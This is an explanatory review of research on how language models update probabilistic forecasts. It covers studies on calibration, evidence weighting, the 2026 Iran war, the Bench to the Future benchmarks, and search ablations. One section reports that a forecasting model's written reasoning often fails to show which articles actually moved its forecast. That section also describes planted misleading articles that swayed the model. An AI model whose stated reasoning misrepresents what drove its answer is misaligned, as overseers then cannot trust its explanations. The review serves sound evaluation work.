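Crowds can also revise by the wrong amount, so a better test is whether outcomes justify the revisions. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each question was a hypothesis that a published experiment had tested, such as whether a certain drug reduces a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell. The models saw results from up to 16 related experiments, but not from that one. The results came in stages, and the models gave a probability at each stage. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the hypotheses were true.

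The measure uses odds. Suppose a model gives two groups of hypotheses the same starting probability, then doubles its odds for one group after reading new results and hardly changes them for the other. The first group should turn out true at twice the odds of the second. If the ratio is smaller, the revision was too large. Igoe and colleagues summarise this in a slope, which is 1 when revisions are the right size, below 1 when they are too large and above 1 when they are too small. With a slope of 0.5, a model that multiplied its odds by four should only have doubled them.

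On average, every model moved its forecast in the right direction, up for supporting results and down for contrary ones, but every model moved too far. An open Qwen model answering without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so when it quadrupled its odds, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. The best slope, 0.89, came from the same Qwen model after Igoe and colleagues trained it on outcomes, using the Brier score as its reward.

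Biologists had also ranked the related experiments by relevance. On the drug questions, they had ranked specific measurements above broad summaries, but Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to the summaries. A political forecaster would make a similar error by giving more weight to a commentator's overview than to the parliamentary timetable.

Jhang's own experiment measures how far a single new sentence moves a model's forecast. In one example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, until someone learns of a water festival nearby. Across 15 setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction on average. When the same sentence began with "Someone said that", 13 of the 15 moved 2 to 9 points less, so they seem to have given hearsay most of the weight they gave a plain statement. Jhang doesn't say whether these moves are too large or too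 small, because the data include only the right direction.

### A war in eleven stages

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, followed the conflict that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, after the models were trained. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote three to five questions for each, 42 in total, whose answers they could check later. At every moment they also asked five open questions, such as how the conflict would end, and did not score the answers.

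The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. At each stage they received up to about 120,000 tokens of news (roughly the length of a long novel) that 12 outlets had published before that moment, newest first. The available pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787. Unlike with a sparse briefing, the difficulty is choosing what matters.

Two researchers read every answer and recorded the probability it gave. The score is 1 minus the average gap between probability and outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.50.

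| Subject | Stages | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 2 | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 3 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 4 | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals | 2 | 7 | 0.67 |

The models did best on how attacks on shipping and gas plants would affect energy markets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that insurers could in practice close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover, without anyone sinking a ship. The models also reasoned well about states' incentives and constraints. The day before the strikes, Claude and Gemini argued that the US had deployed too large a force to withdraw without major concessions. Several models discounted threats of unlimited retaliation and expected Iran to aim at military targets. Claude and GPT-5.4 pointed out that NATO acts by consensus and that nobody had triggered its mutual defence clause.

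The models did worse when they had to decide which political signals to believe. Gemini put the chance of Britain joining the war at "moderate to high", partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Claude gave more weight to the absence of British warships in the Gulf and the government's refusal to join the first strikes. Before the war, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gave a lot of weight to reported progress in the Geneva talks. They gave fairly high chances that Washington would put sanctions and diplomacy first, although they considered strikes imminent when asked about strikes separately.

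The lowest score for any stage, 0.55, came after nine countries had become involved and Israel had sent troops into Lebanon. All five models thought further expansion likely. Claude scored 0.35 and Gemini 0.42, worse than always saying 50%. A vivid week of escalation may have led the models to overestimate the chance of further expansion. But Li and colleagues counted any event that hadn't happened by the time they wrote as a non-event, so some of these forecasts could have come true later.

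The models also predicted a later end to the war as it went on. Claude's estimate rose from a range of two to eight weeks in the first stages to six to twelve weeks at the last. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction probably should have made a larger revision earlier, but a single war can also surprise everyone in the same direction several times.

The measure rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by saying 100%. GPT-5.4's overall score of 0.63, the lowest of the five, may therefore partly reflect caution. The models also seem to have received some news from after a stage's date. In an answer for a stage dated 28 February, Claude discussed the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the paper's timeline puts on 3 March. An outlet may have updated an old article, a problem El Lahib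 and colleagues found in search results.

Much of the praise for the models' strategic reasoning is based on how the researchers interpreted the answers. Tetlock's experts could also explain events persuasively without forecasting them well.

### Removing one article at a time

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what moved its forecast. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. Each question came with news articles, and the model gave a short answer, such as a name, along with its confidence in that answer.

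Sarfati and colleagues ran the full prompt for each of 354 questions, then reran it once for each article, with that article removed. This gave 1,303 pairs of full and reduced prompts. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the confidence. To measure how much the reasoning changed, they compared its wording between the two prompts and subtracted the variation between runs of the same prompt.

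When an article was removed, changes in the model's reasoning were only weakly related to changes in its confidence. The rank correlation was 0.215, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no relation. If the reasoning reflected the evidence, it should have changed most when the model lost an article that mattered. In 460 pairs, removing the article moved the confidence by more than 5 points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

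Some of the 460 changes may be due to chance. When Lu and Zhang ran a forecaster of similar size twice on the same questions, its forecasts differed by 6 points on average. If removing an article had no real effect, there was no effect to find in the reasoning. Random variation also lowers a correlation. Comparing wording is a rough method because a text can keep most of its words and reverse its emphasis.

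Sarfati and colleagues instead added a misleading article, written by another model, to 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. So the model usually cited a planted article that had swayed it, but its reasoning was a poor guide to how much each of several real articles mattered.

Other results suggest that much of the reasoning comes after the model has settled on an answer. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer immediately. On 67% of the questions, it gave the answer it usually gave after reasoning, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

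In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning also tends to reinforce a model's starting view. Their measure relies on the principle that a rational forecaster's current forecast shouldn't predict the direction of its next revision. But on forecasting questions, models from 2024 and 2025 drifted slightly in the direction they already leaned. With each step of reasoning, a forecast that began at 80% rose by about 2 points relative to one that began at 20%. The experiment added no news, so it shows the effect of reasoning alone.

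A rationale therefore lists reasons that fit a forecast, which may not be the ones that moved it. Suppose a model gives the water bill a 40% chance and its rationale focuses on the committee hearing. If removing the hearing from the briefing leaves the forecast at 40%, but removing the vow lowers it to 15%, the forecast depended on the vow. Each version of the briefing needs several runs because forecasts can vary by chance. If three articles report the vow, removing only one may change nothing, even when the forecast depends on the vow.

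The same caution applies to the recency and rumour errors that Karkar and Chopra described from the models' reasoning. They compared forecasts made before and after the models saw the ten snippets, which shows that the snippets together changed the forecasts, but not which ones were responsible.

### Too small or too large?

Yuan and colleagues describe the revisions of EvolveCast's models as too small, while in Karkar and Chopra's examples the snippets moved forecasts by 20 or 30 points. Model size explains only part of this difference, because Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently in EvolveCast and in Lu and Zhang's test. In EvolveCast, it moved in the same direction as the crowd on only 26% of pairs. In Lu and Zhang's test, articles raised its forecasts, which were already too high, by 16 points on average.

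EvolveCast gave the model one headline and compared its revision with the crowd's, while Lu and Zhang gave it summaries of up to ten articles and compared its forecasts with the outcomes. A model that raises its forecast on almost any news does badly on both tests, because it fails to match the crowd when the crowd lowers its forecast or leaves it unchanged, and its own forecasts end up too high. Karkar and Chopra chose their examples to illustrate errors, so typical revisions in their test may have been smaller than the ones they show.

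Models might also change a forecast less once they have stated it, as people often do. Neither EvolveCast nor the war study can show this, because both ask for each forecast afresh, without showing the model its earlier one. The revisions they measure are differences between separate forecasts.

Models revised their forecasts readily when they could see their earlier judgment. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) studied hospital patients' risk of needing a ventilator, keeping the model's earlier assessment fixed and varying the new evidence about the patient's breathing. The revisions grew with the strength of the evidence in over 97% of cases, and neutral evidence changed the assessment little.

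*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports even larger revisions by models that keep a running record of their forecast. One forecast fell from 98% to 45% after the model found that a price high it had relied on might not count under the question's rules. Another rose from 4% to 95%, partly because the model found a market price. Neither study gives a model the same news with and without its earlier forecast, so the effect of having stated a number remains untested.

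The conflicting results would make sense if models vary their revisions too little with the strength of the news. Suppose a model moves the water bill from 10% to 40% on any relevant report. The vow doubles the odds, so the right forecast is 18% and the model's 40% is 22 points too high. The scheduled final vote multiplies the odds by 30, so the right forecast is 77% and 40% is 37 points too low. This model would appear to overreact on a test full of weak headlines and to underreact on one full of decisive news.

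Sarfati and colleagues observed that their model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, which fits this explanation. So does the small discount for hearsay in Jhang's test. The hospital study counts against it, but the researchers in that study had graded the evidence as subtle, moderate or strong. A worsening in a patient's breathing is also fairly easy to grade from the description alone, whereas grading a government's vow takes background knowledge.

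## The same research summary for four models: Bench to the Future 2

Researchers can test how well models judge a briefing by giving several of them the same text and no way to look anything up. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, did this with its benchmark Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which Liptay and colleagues published in April 2026. It gave four models a ready-made research summary for each of 1,417 questions, then compared their forecasts with those the same models made after doing their own research.

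FutureSearch sells forecasts, and its commercial service uses the forecaster that ranks first on this benchmark. All five authors work there but declare no competing interests. The published tables are detailed enough to check several of the company's conclusions, and they do not support all of them.

### Two ways of getting information

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes where the questions came from. In the autumn of 2025, AI agents worked through 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and drafted about 14,000 questions that would resolve by the end of the year. Other agents discarded vague, weak and duplicate questions, which left 1,499. In January 2026, agents looked up the outcomes. A human forecaster checked 100 of these and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have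 cancelled. Liptay and colleagues removed another 82 questions, for example because the wording was ambiguous or someone could have known the outcome in advance.

Most of the questions are about regulation, government, the economy, international security and court cases. One question in the original set asked whether a British bill on criminal sentencing would become law by the end of 2025. Only about 27% of the final 1,417 questions resolved yes. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution has announced a plan and the question asks whether it will happen within three months, the answer is almost always no. The government's promise to pass the water bill is such an announcement.

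The four models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Each made forecasts in two conditions:

- **Own research.** The model searched a frozen collection of about 16 million web pages in up to ten rounds. A typical run took five or six minutes and covered 50 to 300 search snippets and 5 to 20 full pages. The prompt asked for the most accurate forecast the model could produce.
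- **Summary.** The model received a research summary and could not search. The prompt asked it to forecast "based on the information provided".

An agent running on GPT-5, an older model than any of the four, wrote the summaries from the live web in late October 2025. It was instructed to collect everything a forecaster without internet access would need, including base rates, recent events and arguments for yes and for no. The summaries were therefore much fuller than the snippets or headlines in the earlier experiments. But as with a sparse briefing, the model has to rely on facts it did not choose. The dossiers that FutureSearch later published with the questions came from its own forecaster, so repeating the test with them means using different briefings.

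### What the summary changed

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score, summary | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

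Grok's own-research figures cover only 1,300 questions because of technical failures.

The three measures fit together in one equation:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + variance of the outcomes

The variance depends only on the share of questions that resolved yes. Here it is 0.273 × 0.727, or about 0.198, which is also the score from always forecasting the base rate. All four models did much better than that in both conditions.

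Calibration error in this equation is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the actual rates, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps themselves. The overconfident forecaster in the first section was 10 points off on one group and 40 on the other, so its squared calibration error is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085. Its Brier score is then 0.085 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.255, as before. The square root of the squared error gives a typical gap, which for GPT-5.4 was about 10 points after its own research and 16 points with the summary.

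Opus 4.6's performance fell the most when it had to use the summary. Its forecasts were less well calibrated and worse at separating the outcomes, and it went from leading Gemini to trailing it by the same margin. FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* states its conclusion in its title and reports that GPT-5.4 and Grok barely changed.

That is true only of their Brier scores. With the summary, GPT-5.4's refinement rose by 0.011 and Grok's by 0.017, so the summary helped both models tell likely events from unlikely ones much better than their own research had. But their calibration errors also rose, by 0.016 and 0.017, which cancelled the gain. If GPT-5.4 had kept its earlier calibration error, it would have scored 0.140 with the summary, slightly better than Gemini.

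Liptay and colleagues write that calibration got worse for all four models, but Gemini's calibration error was 0.012 both times. They also write that the models did significantly worse with the summaries, although Gemini and Grok each scored 0.002 better.

### Why calibration got worse

Liptay and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, but their figures and those of Bosse and colleagues allow at least a rough check of some explanations.

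The prompt changed along with the source of information. A model told to forecast "based on the information provided" may not use its background knowledge, including how often governments do what they announce. Liptay and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the model to consider base rates and the incentives of powerful people, give extra weight to the status quo, and imagine how its forecast might turn out wrong. The prompt also had the model forecast over longer and shorter periods, to check whether it gave an event the same chance in three months as in a year.

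With this prompt and the same summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.141 to 0.129, about level with the best agent that did its own research. That improvement was about as large as the gap between Gemini and Opus in either condition. But when Opus 4.6 did its own research, it scored 0.131 with either prompt.

Better calibration alone can hardly explain Gemini's gain, because its calibration error would have had to fall from 0.012 to zero. The advice probably also helped it tell likely events from unlikely ones. The advice does not guarantee good calibration, either. Bosse and colleagues had earlier given the same advice and GPT-5 summaries to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and the models' calibration errors were still between 0.013 and 0.018.

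A lean towards yes explains more of the calibration error. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%, while 29% of the questions resolved yes. Calibration error is at least the square of this gap, so the lean accounts for at least 0.006 to 0.016 of errors that ranged from 0.013 to 0.026. The models leaned towards yes even though the prompt told them to favour the status quo.

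The summaries may be partly responsible. GPT-5 was asked to list what made yes more likely and what made no more likely, and a reader who sees both lists may think an unlikely event is about as likely as not. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, even balanced articles raised a small model's forecasts. But agents that did their own research also seem to have leaned towards yes, so the summaries may only have strengthened an existing tendency. A cleaner test would give a model the same summary with and without the two lists.

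Another possibility is that the models don't know what a summary leaves out. An agent that searches the parliament's agenda for a final vote on the water bill and finds none has learned something important. A model reading a summary that doesn't mention a vote can't tell whether none is scheduled or nobody looked. This could explain Opus's loss, since Opus was the best of the four at finding information on its own. It fits GPT-5.4 and Grok less well, because the summaries contained more useful information than those two had found.

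Those two models may have overreacted. A forecaster with little information tends to stay close to the base rate, where it can't be far wrong on average. Grok did this after its own research, and had the best calibration of the four models and the worst refinement. When it received richer evidence, it moved further from the base rate, apparently too far. The models that Igoe and colleagues tested on biology experiments also moved in the right direction but too far. Four models are too few to confirm this explanation, but the two that gained the most refinement from the summaries also had the largest increases in calibration error.

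Giving a model more material can sometimes improve its calibration. On 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five smaller questions related to the main one. For a bill, a smaller question might be whether the vote will be on the agenda by November. Gemini 3 Pro received these forecasts along with the summary. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and its calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while its refinement got slightly worse. Estimating the probability of each step would make it harder to overlook how many things have to happen for the bill to pass. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the same model's calibration error without the smaller questions was only 0.013 on the full set.

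### The strike that did not happen

The tables show how much the models' errors hurt their scores, but not how a model goes wrong on a particular question. One example is in the full record of Opus 4.6's research on the Nigerian university strike, which Liptay and colleagues published. The question was whether the lecturers' union would follow its warning strike with a new one of at least seven days by the end of 2025. The warning strike had begun on 13 October, two days too early to count.

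Partway through its research, Opus noted that the warning strike had reached its seventh day and wrongly concluded that the question had already resolved yes. It soon rechecked the dates, corrected itself and began looking for signs of a second strike.

According to the research summary, talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. Many branches had voted on 20 October to continue the action, and the union's president had threatened a "total" next phase. The Nigeria Labour Congress, a federation of unions, had given the government four weeks to meet the demands. Opus added that most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones, and that the 2022 strike had lasted about eight months. It forecast 72%, and 75% in a second run.

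FutureSearch's own forecaster gave 30%. Much of its evidence was the same, but it drew different conclusions.

| Evidence | Opus 4.6 (72%) | FutureSearch's forecaster (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on five of seven demands | Not enough, because the dispute goes back to 2009 | The two sides are moving towards a deal |
| The Labour Congress's four-week ultimatum | Adds pressure for a strike | Lets the union wait without losing face |
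| What follows a warning strike | Usually an indefinite strike | Usually several weeks' grace for the government |
| Time left in the year | Long, with many chances to escalate | Shortened by the grace period and the Christmas closure |

On 22 October, a day after the latest news in Opus's research, the union's executive suspended the warning strike and gave the government a month. In November the union denied rumours of an indefinite strike, and the December agreement included a 40% pay rise. Opus's forecast of 72% scored 0.52, and the 30% forecast scored 0.09.

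One outcome can't show that 30% was the better forecast, since events with a true chance of 72% fail to happen 28% of the time. Opus's reasoning is stronger evidence against it, because it dropped the caveat that came with the president's threat and treated the threat as a plan.

It also used its base rate carelessly. Warning strikes had tended to lead to longer ones eventually, but this question had a deadline. A month's grace from late October would leave about four weeks for a new strike to start before universities closed for Christmas. Someone who knew the union would have counted how often it had started a second strike that quickly. More searching might have turned up the union's habits, but Opus already had enough evidence to be less sure.

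### Poor forecasts that experts reviewed

Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to look for errors of strategic reasoning in 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, made up of the 5% with the worst scores and the 5% that did worst compared with FutureSearch's forecaster. The experts found serious errors in only 24 and judged most of the forecasts high quality. A good forecast can score badly when something unlikely happens, so a poor score alone is weak evidence of poor judgment.

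The experts sorted the errors into five kinds:

- taking leaders' stated plans as settled, as in the strike case
- misunderstanding what leaders have to gain or lose
- relying on a base rate after the process that produced it had changed
- showing that the most extreme version of an event was unlikely, and then giving too low a chance to a milder version that would also count
- reasoning well towards a forecast and then falling back on a more cautious one

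On Brazil's recycling bill, Opus made two of these errors, relying on an outdated base rate and missing the government's motive. It also gave a lot of weight to industry complaints from 11 September, although it had found a report of a 24 September agreement meant to settle them. FutureSearch's forecaster noticed the coming climate summit and gave the bill a 70% chance.

FutureSearch describes retreating to a cautious forecast as the rarer pattern, but Liptay and colleagues don't give a count for each kind of error. They reran the agent and kept only the cases in which it made the same mistake twice, so these are recurring errors more than one-off slips. They chose which forecasts to review by their scores, which depend on the outcomes, so hindsight may have influenced which ones looked like errors. The review also covers only forecasts that Opus made after its own research. Nobody examined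 the summary forecasts in the same way, so it is unclear whether the extra errors there were of the same kinds.

FutureSearch's forecaster avoided some of these errors, partly by combining several runs and correcting for known biases. Its explanations also focused far more on how the forecast might be wrong, which is one of the principles in the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. On 1,367 questions it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6 with its own research.

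Averaging four agent runs was enough to match the refinement of FutureSearch's forecaster, 0.081, and gave a score of 0.125. Nearly all of the remaining difference in score came from calibration error, which was 0.007 for the average and 0.002 for the forecaster. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overfitted their forecaster to these questions. But it has also done well on questions it couldn't have been fitted to, and FutureSearch lists it as second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament for bots.

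### A library of 52,000 findings

FutureSearch later argued that AI forecasters are limited by their research, not their judgment. Its main evidence, which it describes in *Forecasting accuracy scales with research*, is an experiment with newer models and BTF-3, the next version of the benchmark.

The company collected 4,517 explanations that agents had written for their forecasts on 1,515 questions. A program extracted about 52,000 separate findings from them and discarded the agents' reasoning and probabilities. Each finding had to make sense on its own, with full names and dates. One, for example, was that a court had granted Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro 90 days of house arrest, counted from his discharge from hospital. Some findings recorded that a search had found nothing, which an ordinary summary easily omits.

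An agent first researched a question and made a forecast. The program then selected relevant findings from the library, excluding any dated after the agent's research cutoff or from the agent's own run, and prompted the agent to revise its forecast. With the full library, Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved by 0.0022 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 0.0166. These gains equal the penalties for being about 5 and 13 percentage points off on every question, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain grew each time FutureSearch enlarged the library.

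Opus 5 had less to gain because it had already found more. For each question, the program offered it about 39 findings. It judged 32 of them relevant, but only 9 both relevant and new. FutureSearch also had a judge model compare the facts that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cited on 32 questions. Of the decisive facts, meaning those that nearly settled a question, 24% appeared only in Opus 5's explanations and 7.5% only in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

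Background knowledge may account for some of that difference. The BTF-3 questions date from late April and May 2026. Opus 5's stated training cutoff is May 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff is in February. FutureSearch tested Opus 5 for memory of the outcomes and found none, but it acknowledges that a model with better knowledge of that spring's news can search more precisely.

The company's other argument is based on variation between runs. When it repeated only the final forecasting step on the same findings, the forecasts varied much less than when it repeated the whole process. In three comparisons, the final step accounted for 22% to 29% of the variance and the research for the rest.

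Two runs of the same agent therefore disagree mostly because they found different evidence. Most errors could still come from something other than research, because a model that misreads the same evidence the same way every time adds error without adding variance. For example, Opus 4.6 gave the Nigerian strike 72% and then 75%, two consistent forecasts that were both wrong by the experts' account.

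This variance was also small in an earlier test, in which Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 difficult questions. Its forecasts on a question had an average standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the variance was roughly 0.08², or 0.006. Averaging many runs improves a Brier score by exactly the variance between them, so it would have gained roughly 0.006 on these questions. Gemini's lead over Opus on identical summaries was twice that, at 0.012. On 89 of the 200 questions, all eight Opus runs were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those outcomes were probably unlikely, but more runs of the same model wouldn't have helped with any of them.

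FutureSearch also writes that several leading models, given the same findings, produce similarly well-calibrated forecasts. It gives no scores for this comparison, and the April results don't support the claim. With identical summaries, the four models' Brier scores ranged from 0.141 to 0.163 and their calibration errors from 0.012 to 0.026. The company concluded at the time that Gemini had better judgment than Opus.

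Both statements could be true if newer models have become more alike in judgment. Or short, dated facts may be easier to weigh than a long summary with arguments on both sides. FutureSearch could find out by giving the newer models the April summaries and publishing the scores. Until then, the evidence doesn't establish that research is the whole difference, a claim that favours a company whose product is AI research. Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, an outside page on the benchmark, takes its results from FutureSearch, so it isn't an independent check.

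### How much difference research makes elsewhere

University researchers have also found that research greatly improves models' forecasts, on questions that FutureSearch didn't write. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026. The models forecast each event on several dates, both without tools and with search over 18.8 million dated news articles. The table shows five of the models, scored on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2.

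| Model | No tools | With search | Searches, articles read and calculations per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 22 |
| Equal odds on every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 | – |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 | – |

Search improved all twelve models, though none of them matched the market. Without it, four of the twelve did worse than equal odds.

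Before the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 read up to 15 articles on each event and rated the evidence sufficient, partial or insufficient for an informed forecast. Ye and colleagues could have used these ratings to test forecasting from sparse information directly, but they kept only the events rated sufficient. This filter and a check for leaks removed 148 of the 378 events left at that stage, so there are no scores for the events that the news barely covered.

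Bench to the Future 2 measured how forecasts changed with the amount of news since the previous forecast date. It estimated the amount of news on an event from dated entries in notebooks that the other models kept. Forecasts with search improved by an average of 0.007 from one date to the next in the quarter of cases with the least new evidence, and by 0.071 in the quarter with the most. Without search, forecasts hardly improved even though the models knew the new date, so the gains came from the news and not just from being closer to the deadline.

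Models that recorded more of the new evidence also tended to improve more over an event's lifetime, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation between improvement and the number of searches was only 0.31. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only twelve models, but the difference suggests that recognising useful evidence matters more than searching a lot. That skill is hard to classify as either research or judgment, because a model has to judge an article's importance before recording a fact from it.

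In a third condition, each model could still search and also received its own notebook from the previous date, a briefing it had written for itself. Brier scores improved for six models and worsened for the other six, but forecasts cost less. GPT-5.5's average cost per forecast fell from $5.85 to $3.90, while its score hardly changed (0.564 to 0.571).

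## Letting the model search for itself: the AIA Forecaster and TimeSeek

A forecaster with only a sparse briefing misses whatever it could have learned by searching. Researchers can estimate how much this reduces accuracy by giving a model the same questions with and without search. In most such tests, the model without search sees only the question, so the difference in accuracy is roughly the most a forecaster could lose by having a sparse briefing instead of search, unless the briefing is misleading.

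Search improved all twelve models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2026. Two years earlier, researchers disagreed about whether it helped at all.

### The dispute of 2024

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, first tested 14 models without news on 914 questions from five forecasting sites. Most scored around 0.25 or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, while the sites' human crowds scored 0.149.

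They then built a retrieval system. A model wrote search queries for the question and for related smaller questions, such as those about campaign money and the economy for an election. A program used the queries to search news services, a cheaper model discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest, and the forecasting model received the 15 most relevant summaries in its prompt. It could not get more after reading them.

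GPT-4 scored 0.206 with the best prompts and no news, and 0.186 with the news. Training a second copy of GPT-4 on forecasts that had beaten the crowd brought the score to 0.179. The news improved the score about three times as much as the extra training did, and the careful prompts barely improved it.

Two other projects found no such gain. *ForecastBench* (2024) is a benchmark of questions that are still open when a model answers. According to Alur and colleagues, its best model did not use search, and adding a search step made forecasts less accurate. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found no significant difference between models with and without internet access. The paper treats this as no evidence either way, rather than as evidence that search doesn't help.

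### Bridgewater's explanation

Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater, an investment firm, built the AIA Forecaster. It runs ten agents on each question, usually using OpenAI's o3. Each agent chooses its own searches and makes its own forecast. A supervisor model then reviews the ten forecasts, and a formula adjusts the result.

To explain the 2024 results, they tested several kinds of search on 498 ForecastBench questions, without the supervisor or the formula. They used two unnamed commercial search providers. With fixed queries, the model wrote three searches in advance and read the results.

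| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Provider B, fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Provider B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Provider A, fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Provider A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Fixed queries to provider B, the weaker of the two, were hardly better than no search, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the earlier projects had searched badly. But the choice of provider mattered slightly more than letting the model search again. Switching from B to A improved the score by about 0.004 with either search method, while switching from fixed to agentic search improved it by about 0.003 with either provider. Provider A answers questions directly. B returns web pages, and Alur and colleagues suspect that little of the text on them is relevant.

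These differences are small compared with the random variation in the system. Two of the paper's tables each report the score of a single run, chosen at random, on the same questions. The scores are 0.1182 and 0.1199, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between no search and the weakest search.

Halawi and colleagues also used fixed queries, and they gained 0.020. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. All of theirs came from forecasting sites, whereas most of ForecastBench's come from datasets such as share prices, weather records and chess ratings. Reading the news doesn't help much in predicting whether a share price will be higher in a month. Only 76 of the 498 questions came from prediction markets, and on those agentic search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085.

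Search mattered most on the live questions that Alur and colleagues collected in August 2025. On the 64 that had closed by 26 August, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111. A score of 0.361 corresponds to forecasts that were typically 60 percentage points off. The model's training data ended more than a year before these questions.

The 64 questions are probably an unusually hard sample for a model without news. A market on whether something will happen by a certain date often closes early because the event has happened, so the first markets to close include many where it did. A model that sensibly gives most such markets a low chance will do badly on these. Even so, how much worse a system does without search depends on the questions. For the same system, the gap ranged from 0.009 on the mixed set to 0.26 on the live one.

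Search also helped the supervisor. A supervisor that only read the ten agents' reasoning and wrote its own forecast scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average of the ten (0.1140), because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that looked for disagreements and ran new searches to settle them scored 0.1125. For example, when two agents relied on different base rates, it could look up the right one. The supervisor that could only read was much like a model with a briefing, since it had plenty of text and no way to check it.

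### A market price as a one-number briefing

Alur and colleagues' second explanation for the 2024 results is that many of the prompts included a market price. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 30 cents, which implies a chance of about 30%. The price combines what many traders know into one number. For example, when Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that his company's model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the price of a contract on its release by the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. Someone who saw only the price could make a good forecast without knowing about the announcement.

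They tested this on the 76 market questions by giving the model the price, search, both or neither.

| What the forecaster had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model, no search, no price | 0.116 |
| Model, no search, with price | 0.103 |
| The price alone, with no model | 0.096 |
| Model with agentic search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with agentic search and price | 0.075 |

Giving the price to a model without search improved its score by 0.013, which is 42% of the improvement from search. But the model with the price still scored worse (0.103) than the price alone. It had no information newer than the price, so an expert in its position would have left the number almost unchanged. The model adjusted it, on average in the wrong direction. The best model in ForecastBench made the same mistake, scoring 0.109 on these questions when given the price.

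Alur and colleagues say that a price in the prompt strongly reduces the effect of search, but their figures don't support this for agentic search, which improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. A price might still hide the benefit of a weak search, because three fixed queries may turn up little that traders don't already know. They didn't test a weak search with a price, so this part of their explanation is only plausible.

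The model with search also beat the price alone, 0.085 to 0.096, but that isn't strong evidence that it knew more than the traders. A group of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) beat the price by more, scoring 0.074, and even that gap was not statistically significant on these 76 questions.

The result reversed on a harder set of 322 markets on politics, the economy and AI. Alur and colleagues asked about each market on five dates, and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, worse than the market price at 0.111. A mix of about one-third model and two-thirds price scored 0.106, better than either, so the model's research added something that the traders had missed.

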